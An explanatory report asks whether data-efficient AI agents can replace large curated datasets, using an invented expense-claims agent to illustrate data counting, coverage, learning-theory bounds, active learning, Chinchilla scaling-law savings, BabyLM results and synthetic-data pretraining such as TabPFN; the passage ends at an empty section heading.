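# Can data-efficient AI agents replace large curated datasets, and how reliable is what they learn from small ones?

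## What counts as learning from little data

Data-efficient, or sample-efficient, learning is machine learning that reaches a given level of performance from few examples of a task or few attempts at it. The image classifiers of the 2010s often learned from curated datasets, collections of a million or more pictures that people had gathered, checked and labelled. Making such a dataset takes money, time and expert attention. Newer systems can often learn a task from a handful of worked examples, which researchers call few-shot learning, or from a short period of trial and error. Wang (2026), in *From Few-Shot Learning to Data-Efficient Intelligence*, describes the underlying problem as how a system can learn reliably from limited experience. A hospital department or a small firm with such a system would not need a large dataset for every new task. But it might also act on the system's output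 without anyone having noticed that the few examples left out something important.

### How a model learns

A modern AI model is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple calculations joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. During training, the model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights store what the model has learned.

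The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the building of a general-purpose model into stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. In this stage, a language model typically learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as a collection of radiological images, and changes the model's weights again.

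A model can also pick up a task through in-context learning, which doesn't change its weights. The user puts a few solved cases into the model's input, before the case that needs an answer, and the model continues the pattern. This is quick and needs no training equipment, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), leaving the weights alone limits how much a model can learn. The examples affect the model's answers only while they are in the input, so somebody has to save them to use them again.

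In reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own attempts. The model tries a task and receives a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by checking the result, for instance by running code against a set of tests. What this method can achieve depends heavily on the earlier stages of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". If a model never produces a good attempt, the reward has nothing to strengthen.

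An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's accounting software. *Beyond Scaling*, a survey of data-efficient agents by Wang, Luo and colleagues, describes a loop in which the agent takes in the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and receives feedback that becomes part of the next round's input. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it chooses these actions itself. Its choices affect what data it gathers, because an agent that never opens a certain menu gets no experience of what the menu does. Someone assembling a curated dataset, by contrast, can decide in advance what goes into it.

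### One office task, five counts

Suppose a firm wants an agent to process expense claims. The agent must open each claim, read the receipt, choose a budget code, check the amount against the firm's limits, then file the claim or send it back. Staff choose 50 past claims and write out how to handle each one correctly, in about 2,000 tokens per claim. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on the full set of 50 examples three times. The agent then practises in a copy of the accounting software, making four attempts at each claim and taking about 30 actions per attempt. A program compares the agent's entry with the accountant's and issues the reward.

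The firm could truthfully announce that its agent had learned the job from 50 examples. The pretrained model in this example is Kimi K2, because its developers published their figures. It learned from 15.5 trillion tokens and has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The firm's figures below are invented for illustration.

| Count | Amount |
|---|---|
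| Pretraining data | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Examples of the task | 50 claims, or about 100,000 tokens |
| Environment interactions | 200 attempts, or about 6,000 actions |
| Pool behind the examples | 8,000 archived claims, plus 300 for choosing the settings |
| Computation | About 3 × 10²⁴ operations in pretraining and 10¹⁸ for the new task |

The pretraining text is 155 million times as long as the 50 examples, and it supplies most of the agent's prior, meaning everything a learner knows or assumes before it sees the data for a new task. Whether to count this text depends on the purpose. For the firm, pretraining is a cost that another company has already paid, and the practical question is how much new data the next task will need. A comparison with a human trainee, however, has to include the pretraining text. The 2026 essay *the sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person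 hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. A reader's comment on another essay, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, distinguishes between the same two purposes.

Some of an agent's prior knowledge comes from people. If an engineer adds the firm's written expenses policy to the agent's instructions, the agent may handle a kind of claim missing from the 50 examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished a system's ability to handle situations new to it from its ability to handle situations new to both it and its developer. A rule that the developer wrote in can produce the first ability without the second.

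The size of a dataset depends on how it is counted. Our World in Data (2026) defines it as the number of distinct training examples, so three passes through 50 claims still count as 50 examples. But the same claim can carry more or less information, depending on whether it comes with a single label, "approved" or "refused", or a note on every step of the correct procedure, which takes an accountant far longer to write. Wang and colleagues therefore count samples, labels and interactions separately.

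When data is counted in interactions, the total can differ thirtyfold depending on the definition, since an attempt at a claim may count as one interaction or as thirty. Wang and colleagues object that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, treat attempts as if they took no resources. Each attempt uses tools and time, a person may have to check the outcome, and a mistake in live software can do damage. The experience also becomes outdated when a supplier redesigns the software. Interpreting a published count also requires knowing how the agent was trained. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent gathers experience by trial and error, and the researchers then train its weights on the record. They attribute all the environment samples to the gathering stage because the later training makes no new attempts. This counts the interactions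 correctly, but the resources used in the later training have to be counted separately.

The larger pool is the easiest item to overlook. Accountants had to settle all 8,000 archived claims before staff could pick 50 good ones, so a firm that opened last month could not copy the method. The other 300 claims in the table were used to compare different wordings of the agent's instructions. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) criticised earlier research for choosing prompts this way, with large sets of extra examples, and then describing the system as learning from a few. The paper kept the term "true few-shot learning" for cases in which the choice of prompt and settings also relies only on those few examples. If a stronger AI model writes the 50 solutions, a technique known as distillation, the examples also depend on the data used to train that teacher model.

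By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so pretraining takes 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each practice attempt is 20,000 tokens long, fine-tuning and practice together take roughly 10¹⁸, less than a millionth as many. More computation can also make up for having less data. An agent that makes 64 attempts at each example instead of 5 can learn more from it, but uses about thirteen times the computation. For that reason, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) plots progress against both data and computation. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of how agents learn after pretraining, concludes that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when researchers report the two together.

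### Quantity, quality and coverage

Counting data measures its quantity but not its content. In September 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, which distinguishes three things a developer may be short of.

Quantity means more data of the kind the developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles or more programming exercises of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teach the same skills through better demonstrations. Forethought's example is a set of step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, prepared by experts. Filtering out poor material also counts as improving quality. Coverage means data that show knowledge and skills missing from the existing data. For example, a developer might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how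 an analyst builds one.

Coverage is the share of the situations met in use that the training data represent. It can be poor even when every example is correct. Suppose one expense claim in a hundred involves an airline refund, which needs special treatment. If staff draw 50 claims at random, the chance that none of them involves a refund is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Careful people tend to choose clear receipts and cases on which every accountant agrees, which gives worse coverage than drawing at random. Choosing this way raises the quality of the set but may leave out the awkward claims. Rechecking the 50 answers would not reveal the loss, because the answers are correct.

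The full archive would contain about 80 such refunds. The larger dataset helps here because it covers more kinds of cases, but adding data does not always add coverage. For example, if the firm has never had an office abroad, 8,000 domestic claims contain no more foreign tax receipts than 50 do.

### Two questions in place of one

Whether a small dataset can replace a large one therefore depends on whether it can yield the same performance on familiar cases and the same reliability on unfamiliar ones.

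Chollet distinguishes local from broad generalisation. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, meaning a known range of situations that occur with known frequencies. A new taxi receipt from the same city is one such case. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, extends to situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. When the firm opens an office in Zurich, claims begin to arrive in another currency and under other tax rules. The agent then faces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in its training data and those it encounters in use.

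The firm can answer the first question with an ordinary test and still learn nothing about the second. If it tries its agent on 200 more claims from the archive, an agent that mishandles every airline refund will still score about 99 per cent, and the test will include no Swiss claims. Which cases are unfamiliar also depends on the dataset. An airline refund is routine for an agent that has learned from 8,000 claims but may be completely new to one that has learned from 50, so two agents with nearly equal scores can fail on different kinds of claim.

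An agent can be reliable on an unfamiliar case without knowing the answer. One that stops to ask an accountant about the Swiss receipt is more useful than one that confidently files it under the wrong code. Reliability therefore includes calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Forethought treats the need for large amounts of data and the failure to apply learning to new situations as probably intertwined, and deliberately uses "sample efficiency" for both. That may be reasonable in a forecast about AI in general. But using one term for both hides the case that matters to a firm deciding whether to trust an agent with its accounts, where the agent learned the common claims quickly but has no sound basis for handling the rare ones.

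### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use learning theory to prove how many examples suffice for a given accuracy, but each proof holds only under its assumptions, which often include that future cases resemble past ones. In controlled experiments, they can trace a failure to its cause by changing the amount or content of the data while holding the rest of the procedure fixed. These experiments are less informative about how often that failure occurs in ordinary work. Pretraining adds another difficulty, because a supposedly new task may have appeared in the trillions of tokens used for training. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting inflation of test scores data contamination.

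Work with robots and in laboratories shows whether an apparent saving in data holds up when each attempt uses materials, machine time or a day of waiting. Human learners are evidence that a great deal can be learned from limited experience. Forecasts that AI will come to match them, such as Forethought's, rely on this, but how closely human and machine learning compare is disputed. Recorded failures in medicine and research establish that people have acted on models with unnoticed gaps. These records can't be used to estimate how often this leads to failure, because few people write up cases where nothing went wrong. Tests of detection methods measure how often a warning comes before the mistake, but only for the kinds of gap that the testers thought to include.

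## What learning theory allows

### Why examples alone never settle the answer

Past cases, however many, don't determine how a learner should treat a case that isn't among them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. Suppose it has tried six kinds and liked none of them. There are four possibilities for the remaining two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. All four fit the six observations. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be entirely right in one of the four, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If the four are equally likely, its average score is the same as for a coin toss, even if it predicts that the last two kinds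 will be tasty because the first six were bad.

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. On average over all the ways in which the world could label the cases, every learning algorithm has the same error on cases it hasn't seen. This average treats every labelling of the unseen cases as equally likely, which means that old cases carry no information about new ones and nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified this assumption, and they defend a weaker claim that doesn't need it. They argue that for any procedure that turns data mechanically into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other procedure does well.

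In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove that any learning algorithm can do badly on some task if it sees fewer examples than half the number of possible cases. Some rule solves that task perfectly, but the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up with an error rate of 12.5 per cent or more.

A learner therefore needs a prior that favours some rules over others, and no computer program can implement one that is good enough for every task. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining the predictions of every predictor that a computer could run. This combination would do nearly as well as its best member, but no program can compute it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by giving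 a probability for each next digit. An opponent can run the same program and always choose a digit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can calculate the resulting sequence, yet the program never learns to predict it.

Machine learning works in practice because real tasks are unlike a random draw from all possible tasks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, support this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Almost no random data have a short program, but the real datasets they examined compressed well, which means that short programs can produce them. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. The researchers rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, trained networks designed for photographs on them, and could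 still prove that the networks' accuracy would carry over to new rows. Even untrained language models were more likely to generate simple continuations of a sequence.

These results give good reason to expect one general method to work on many tasks. They help less in choosing between two simple rules. Suppose that, among the firm's 50 claims, every approved claim was small and from a registered supplier, and every refused claim was large and from an unregistered supplier. "Approve small claims" and "approve claims from registered suppliers" then fit the data equally well and are about equally simple. To choose between them, the agent needs either the firm's expenses policy or a claim on which the two rules give different results.

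### How many examples are enough

Once a prior has narrowed the possibilities, theory can put a number on the data. Suppose the learner starts with a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is always correct, and picks any rule that agrees with all n of its examples. Let ε be the error rate it can tolerate and δ the chance of failure it can tolerate. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

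n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm.

To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one agrees with all n examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

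For an error rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, about 1,690 examples suffice when there are 2²⁰ candidate rules, or about a million, because ln|H| is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. With 2⁵ candidates, or 32, about 650 suffice. Prior knowledge that cuts a million rules to 32 therefore reduces the number of examples needed by about 1,040, or 69 for each halving of the number of candidates.

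An easy task may take fewer examples than the formula gives, but prior knowledge can reduce the number only so far when examples arrive at random. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that the number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Suppose the learner has just two candidate rules, and they differ only on airline refunds, which make up 1 per cent of the firm's claims. The learner can't choose between the rules until it has seen a refund, and it needs about 300 random claims for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

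The firm has 50 examples. Even if they were a random sample, the formula would guarantee only an error rate below 13 per cent with 32 candidates, and below 34 per cent with a million.

The assumption that one of the candidates is perfectly correct is also strong. Two accountants may file the same client dinner under different codes, and then no rule can match every past decision. The learner can only aim for an error rate within ε of the best candidate's. The number of examples in the textbook's guarantee then rises to 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². With a million candidates, that is about 351,000, some 200 times as many as before.

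Counting candidates in this way gives absurd answers for large neural networks. If every weight is a 64-bit number, a model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2, can represent so many different rules that the guarantee would require around 10¹⁸ examples. Yet engineers do fine-tune such models on a few dozen. A more useful calculation gives each rule h its own prior probability P(h), which the learner must fix before it sees the examples. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound of this type. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a rule's error rate in use exceeds its error rate on the training examples by no more than

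√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound doesn't include the number of weights. Keeping the difference within ten percentage points, again with a 5 per cent chance of failure, takes about 320 examples for a rule with a prior probability of 1 in 32, about 840 for one with a prior probability of one in a million, and about 35,000 for one with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Probabilities add up to one, so a prior that reduces the number of examples needed to learn some rules has to increase the number needed for others. If pretraining acts as such a prior, it favours accounting practices that are common in the pretraining text. The agent could then learn a conventional expenses policy from very few claims, but might need many more to learn the policy of a firm that, for some historical reason, records taxi fares under "training".

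All these guarantees assume that the training examples are independent random draws from the same distribution as the cases the agent will handle. The firm broke that assumption at the start, when its staff picked the 50 claims by hand. Later changes in the mix of claims can do more damage. Suppose a new contract has employees flying every week, and airline refunds rise from 1 to 30 per cent of claims. If an agent gets every refund wrong and everything else right, its error rate will also rise from 1 to 30 per cent, with no change in its weights. The archive contains no Swiss claims, so the formula sets no limit on the error for them.

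### When the learner chooses its own data

An autonomous agent can choose its own examples, and for some tasks it then needs far fewer of them. Suppose accounting software automatically approves every claim up to a limit somewhere between 0 and 1,000 euros, and the agent has to locate that limit to within one euro. If it learns from claims of random amounts, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them before some fall close enough to the limit. If it can submit test claims, it starts with 500 euros. When the software approves that, the limit must be higher, so the agent tries 750, and it keeps halving the range that remains. After ten tests the range is 1,000/2¹⁰ euros, or slightly less than one.

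Researchers call this active learning, and they call learning from randomly drawn labels passive learning. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) compares the two for a threshold on a line when every label is correct. The number of labels needed grows with 1/ε in passive learning but only with the logarithm of 1/ε in active learning. No strategy can guarantee locating the limit this precisely in fewer than about ten tests, because each yes-or-no answer may rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities.

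An active learner need never do worse than a passive one, since it can always ask for the labels of random cases. Whether it does much better depends on the problem's structure. Suppose the software approves claims from all of the firm's 1,000 suppliers, except possibly one. Testing a claim from one supplier gives no information about the rest, so the agent may have to try almost all of them. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures this difference with a quantity called the star number. Roughly, it is the largest number of cases for which a rule's answer to any one could change without changing its answers to the others. The star number is 2 for the spending limit and 1,000 for the suppliers. Active learning has a clear advantage when the star number is far below d/ε, where d measures how flexible the set of rules is. In both examples d is 1 and d/ε is 1,000, so active learning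 helps a great deal in finding the limit and almost not at all in finding the supplier. An agent likewise has no quick way to find rare exceptions that have nothing in common, unless it has prior knowledge of where to look.

Wrong answers also reduce the advantage. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. A single early error then sends the search into the wrong half of the range for good. If the errors are independent, the agent can run each test seven times and take the majority answer. This finds the limit with a probability of about 97 per cent after 70 tests, still far fewer than 1,000. Repetition doesn't help if an accountant makes the same mistake every time, and it takes many more tests if decisions near the limit are almost random. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (2011) notes that early methods for handling arbitrary errors gain at most a constant factor over passive learning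 once the required accuracy is high enough. *Activized Learning* (2011) proves that this is sometimes unavoidable, because every active method has some noisy problem on which it can't improve on the 1/ε rate of passive learning.

The figure of ten also assumes that the agent may invent a claim for any amount. If it may ask only about real claims, it needs a pool of roughly 1,000 to find one close to each amount it wants to test, although an accountant has to label only ten of them.

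A more serious weakness is that the search works only if there is a single limit. Suppose the limit is 800 euros, but since an old fraud case the software has also sent every claim between 400 and 450 euros to a manager. The agent tests 500, 750, 875 and then amounts closer and closer to 800. It reports the correct limit but misses the band, whereas 1,000 random claims spread evenly over the range would have included about 50 from it. An agent that chooses its data needs fewer labels because it skips cases that its prior already settles, so it gets no evidence if the prior is wrong about them.

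### How far a larger model can replace data

None of these formulas predicts how much text a language model needs. For that, researchers use scaling laws, which they fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results as

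L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With so small a β, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data.

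Model size and training data can partly replace each other. As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier model that had used the same amount of computation for 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, on a wide range of tasks. Someone short of data would want to do the opposite and use a larger model, but the team's scaling formula limits how much missing data a larger model can make up for.

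Start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one that divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data so that the loss is as low as possible. Since computation is about 6ND, a model that is 1 per cent larger has to use about 1 per cent less data. The size term then falls by about α per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about β per cent of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel out:

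α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues give for the best model size leads to the same condition. Now let the model grow without limit while the loss stays the same. The size term falls to zero, so the data term can rise to 1 + β/α times its old value. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

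(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. It doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for large and small starting models. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds it to about ten when comparing models with people. A model that starts smaller than the optimum could save more, because size accounts for more of its loss.

The original exponents were inaccurate because the fitting program stopped too early and Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the values they printed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of dots in one of the original paper's charts, then fitted the law again. The original law implied about 70 training tokens per weight, while the corrected law implies about 20, which matches the 20 used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected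 exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of about 7.1 times. Moving each exponent up or down by its standard error of 0.02 gives values between 6.4 and 8.0.

A model of finite size achieves much of the saving:

| Model size compared with the compute-optimal start | Data saving, original exponents | Data saving, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
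| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

The larger data savings lie outside the range in which the law fits well. A model 100 times larger than one with 20 tokens per weight, trained on about a fifth of the data, has 0.04 tokens per weight. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, because the formula described them badly. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs that used similar amounts of computation, for unclear reasons. If very large models trained on very little data generally behave like this, the true saving is smaller than the formula predicts.

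The law is much more reliable for balancing model size and data than for extrapolating far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the recommended balance held up. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for versions of the law that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. They didn't calculate the saving from unlimited model size, but it depends on the same uncertain exponents. They also list other forms of the law, including one that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power.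 The derivation above still works for that form, though the fitted exponents, and therefore the saving, could differ.

The calculation covers only one way to save data, making the same kind of model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on each token only once, so the law leaves out any gain from repeating data. They also used only standard transformers. Another architecture or training method might have a higher β, and they encourage researchers to look for one. At β = 0.5, the best rate that theory allows for this kind of training, halving the data term would take 4 times as much data instead of 12.

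The constants in the law describe models trained from random weights. A pretrained model starts with a much stronger prior about the expense claims, and the law sets no lower limit on how many claims such a model needs.

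## Experiments: training from scratch on limited data

To find out how much a model can learn from a small dataset without pretraining, researchers start from random weights and limit the amount of real data.

### Language from a child's share of words

A child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives this gap as the reason for an annual competition that began in 2023. The Strict track allows 100 million words of training text and the Strict-Small track 10 million. Entrants can choose their own text and training method. At first they could train on the text as many times as they liked, but since 2025 the organisers have limited the total number of words a model sees, counting repeats, to ten times the size of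 the dataset. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), the call for the fourth edition, keeps both tracks and adds a multilingual one.

Progress has been uneven. For 2025 the organisers retrained the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, as a baseline. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests in the Strict track, while the winning entry, Simple Diffusion, averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner reached 58.3 and the baseline 57.3. That winner was trained to guess hidden words, and its developers hid hard-to-predict words more often than easy ones. Strict allows ten times as much text as Strict-Small, but its top score was less than five points higher.

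Qiushi Engine, an AI system that reviewed the literature, ran the experiments and analysed the results itself, produced the top model on the 2026 Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September. The model's overall score, on a different set of tests from 2025, was 42.25, against 41.80 for the best model from anyone else. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system hid more of the nearby words that give an answer away, so that the model had to use information from further back.

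Ten leading models compared by Yang and colleagues still lack basic skills. Given two sentences, the models preferred the grammatical one 67 to 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On a test of everyday physical knowledge they scored 36 to 41, where guessing would give 37.5. They scored only 17 to 29 on working out where an object is after someone has moved it.

Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the models with prompts instead of fine-tuning them for each task, and concluded that models trained on so little data don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A language model's ability to learn from a few examples in its input therefore comes partly from training on a large dataset.

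*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several of these studies and found that making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects. Putting simple sentences before complex ones hasn't helped consistently either. The paper also points out that GPT-BERT's original training text came in equal parts from the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection written by a large language model. A third of the text therefore reflected far more data than the word limit suggests. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the top team included 6.76 million words of added facts in a mixture of 93 million. Entrants can therefore improve the quality and coverage of their text within a word limit by choosing what to include.

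### Rereading the same text

The scaling law in the previous section assumes that a model reads each token once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition adds. They found that up to about four passes over a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Their formula for the value of k passes, counted in passes of new text, is

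1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k−1)/15.4))

Four passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes of new text, and sixteen are worth about 10.6. The value never exceeds 16.4, no matter how many times the text is repeated.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that extra passes can do harm, although this formula implies that they never do. They gave models 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. After too many passes, a model with 300 million weights began to predict new text less well because it was overfitting, or fitting the peculiarities of its training text. Muennighoff and colleagues had left most such runs out of their fit. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, since a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each size.

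The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so that a pattern has to keep recurring in the data to survive. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily with size:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. At 1.4 billion weights the predicted loss is already within 0.04 of the limit, so a still larger single model would gain little.

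Kim and colleagues did better with an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random weights and average their predictions. They cite a theory that a single network tends to learn one of several useful patterns, while separately trained networks learn different ones. In the expenses example, one network might learn to use the size of a claim and another whether the supplier is registered, and their average would use both.

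An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Under the team's rule of thumb for ensembles, each model trains on the text 16 times, so training all five takes 80 times the computation of training one model on it once. The computation needed to run an ensemble is easier to reduce. Kim and colleagues had eight small models generate text, then trained one small model on that text and the original data. That model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

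Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest, has since taken this approach further. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on separate text wins. The starting model had a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes on eight H100 chips. By late April, an ensemble had reached 3.001 after 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times as much chip time.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to build an ensemble by collecting many models from each training run. The method repeatedly raises and then lowers the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Later copies also learn from the predictions of the copy before them. With 256 passes over the text, the method reached about the same loss as the April record. The team estimates that a standard baseline would need 12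 times the data to match this. Going to 960 passes raised the estimate only to 12.9 times.

These savings look larger than those of Kim and colleagues partly because the baseline is weaker. They compared their models with a tuned method that already repeated its data, whereas the Slowrun baseline, Nanochat, reads its text once. An ordinary ensemble with 256 passes already reaches about 10 times on the Slowrun measure. Mandal and colleagues also set the weight of each copy using a small amount of extra text that isn't included in the 100 million tokens.

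Both teams measure loss on text from the same distribution as the training data, so their results mainly concern familiar cases. Absolute performance is also low. The 960-pass ensemble correctly answers only 49 per cent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science.

### Data that nobody had to collect

A developer can also give a model a prior by training it on artificial data first. Lee and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. The researchers generated many grids, each with its own random rule, and used a file-compression program to discard sequences that were trivial or close to random noise. The model then learned to predict how each grid would develop, which required inferring the hidden rule from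 the earlier steps.

The model trained on about 160 million tokens of this material, then on ordinary text. It reached a given level of performance 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without the preparation, so if each token appears only once, it needed 29 to 38 per cent less text. Preparing the model with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times as much, helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. The grids contain no words or facts, so the model had probably learned a general way of finding rules in its input.

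*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) instead makes new text from the text a developer already has. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it misses what they have in common. In this method, an existing program finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, and a language model learns to write one document of each pair from the other. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection. From an essay about a café, for example, it might write a guide to making coffee. Models with 3 and 6 billion weights did better when trained on the original and new documents together than on repeated text. Their question answering improved by up to about 60 per cent as much as it would have with 20 times as much unique text. The method takes extra computation to find the pairs, train the language model and generate the documents. The new documents can present the collection's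 subjects from new angles, but the method has no source of information about subjects the collection omits.

Synthetic data can replace real data almost entirely when people can describe the general form of a problem. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes predictions from tables, such as a list of patients with their test results and diagnoses. Its training tables come from a program that works as follows:

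1. It draws a random network of causes and effects and gives each link a random mathematical relationship.
2. It sends random numbers and noise through the network to produce the rows of a table.
3. It picks some quantities as columns and one as the answer to predict.
4. It hides the answer in some rows, and TabPFN learns to fill it in from the others.

The version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) was trained on about 130 million artificial tables. A user enters a real table, including the rows that need answers, and TabPFN predicts the missing answers by in-context learning. BabyLM models don't acquire this ability from 100 million words, and TabPFN acquires it only for tables.

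The training procedure rewards TabPFN for giving high probability to the hidden answers. With enough training, its prediction for an answer y in a row x, given a table D, approaches

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) × p(h | D)

where the sum runs over every rule h that the generating program could have used. A rule counts for more if the program often produces it and if it fits the table. The program therefore supplies the prior P(h) from the previous section, and the designers can change that prior by rewriting the program.

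In classification tests on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. With half the rows, it did about as well as the best older method with all of them. The original version was limited to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the version in the 2025 paper to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and one variant also learned from real tables. Large tables are difficult partly because the model has to process the whole table as its input.

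If the firm's 50 claims include no airline refunds, TabPFN has to predict how the firm treats them from the kinds of relationship in its synthetic training tables, which contain no information about the firm's policy.

### Puzzles with a thousand training tasks

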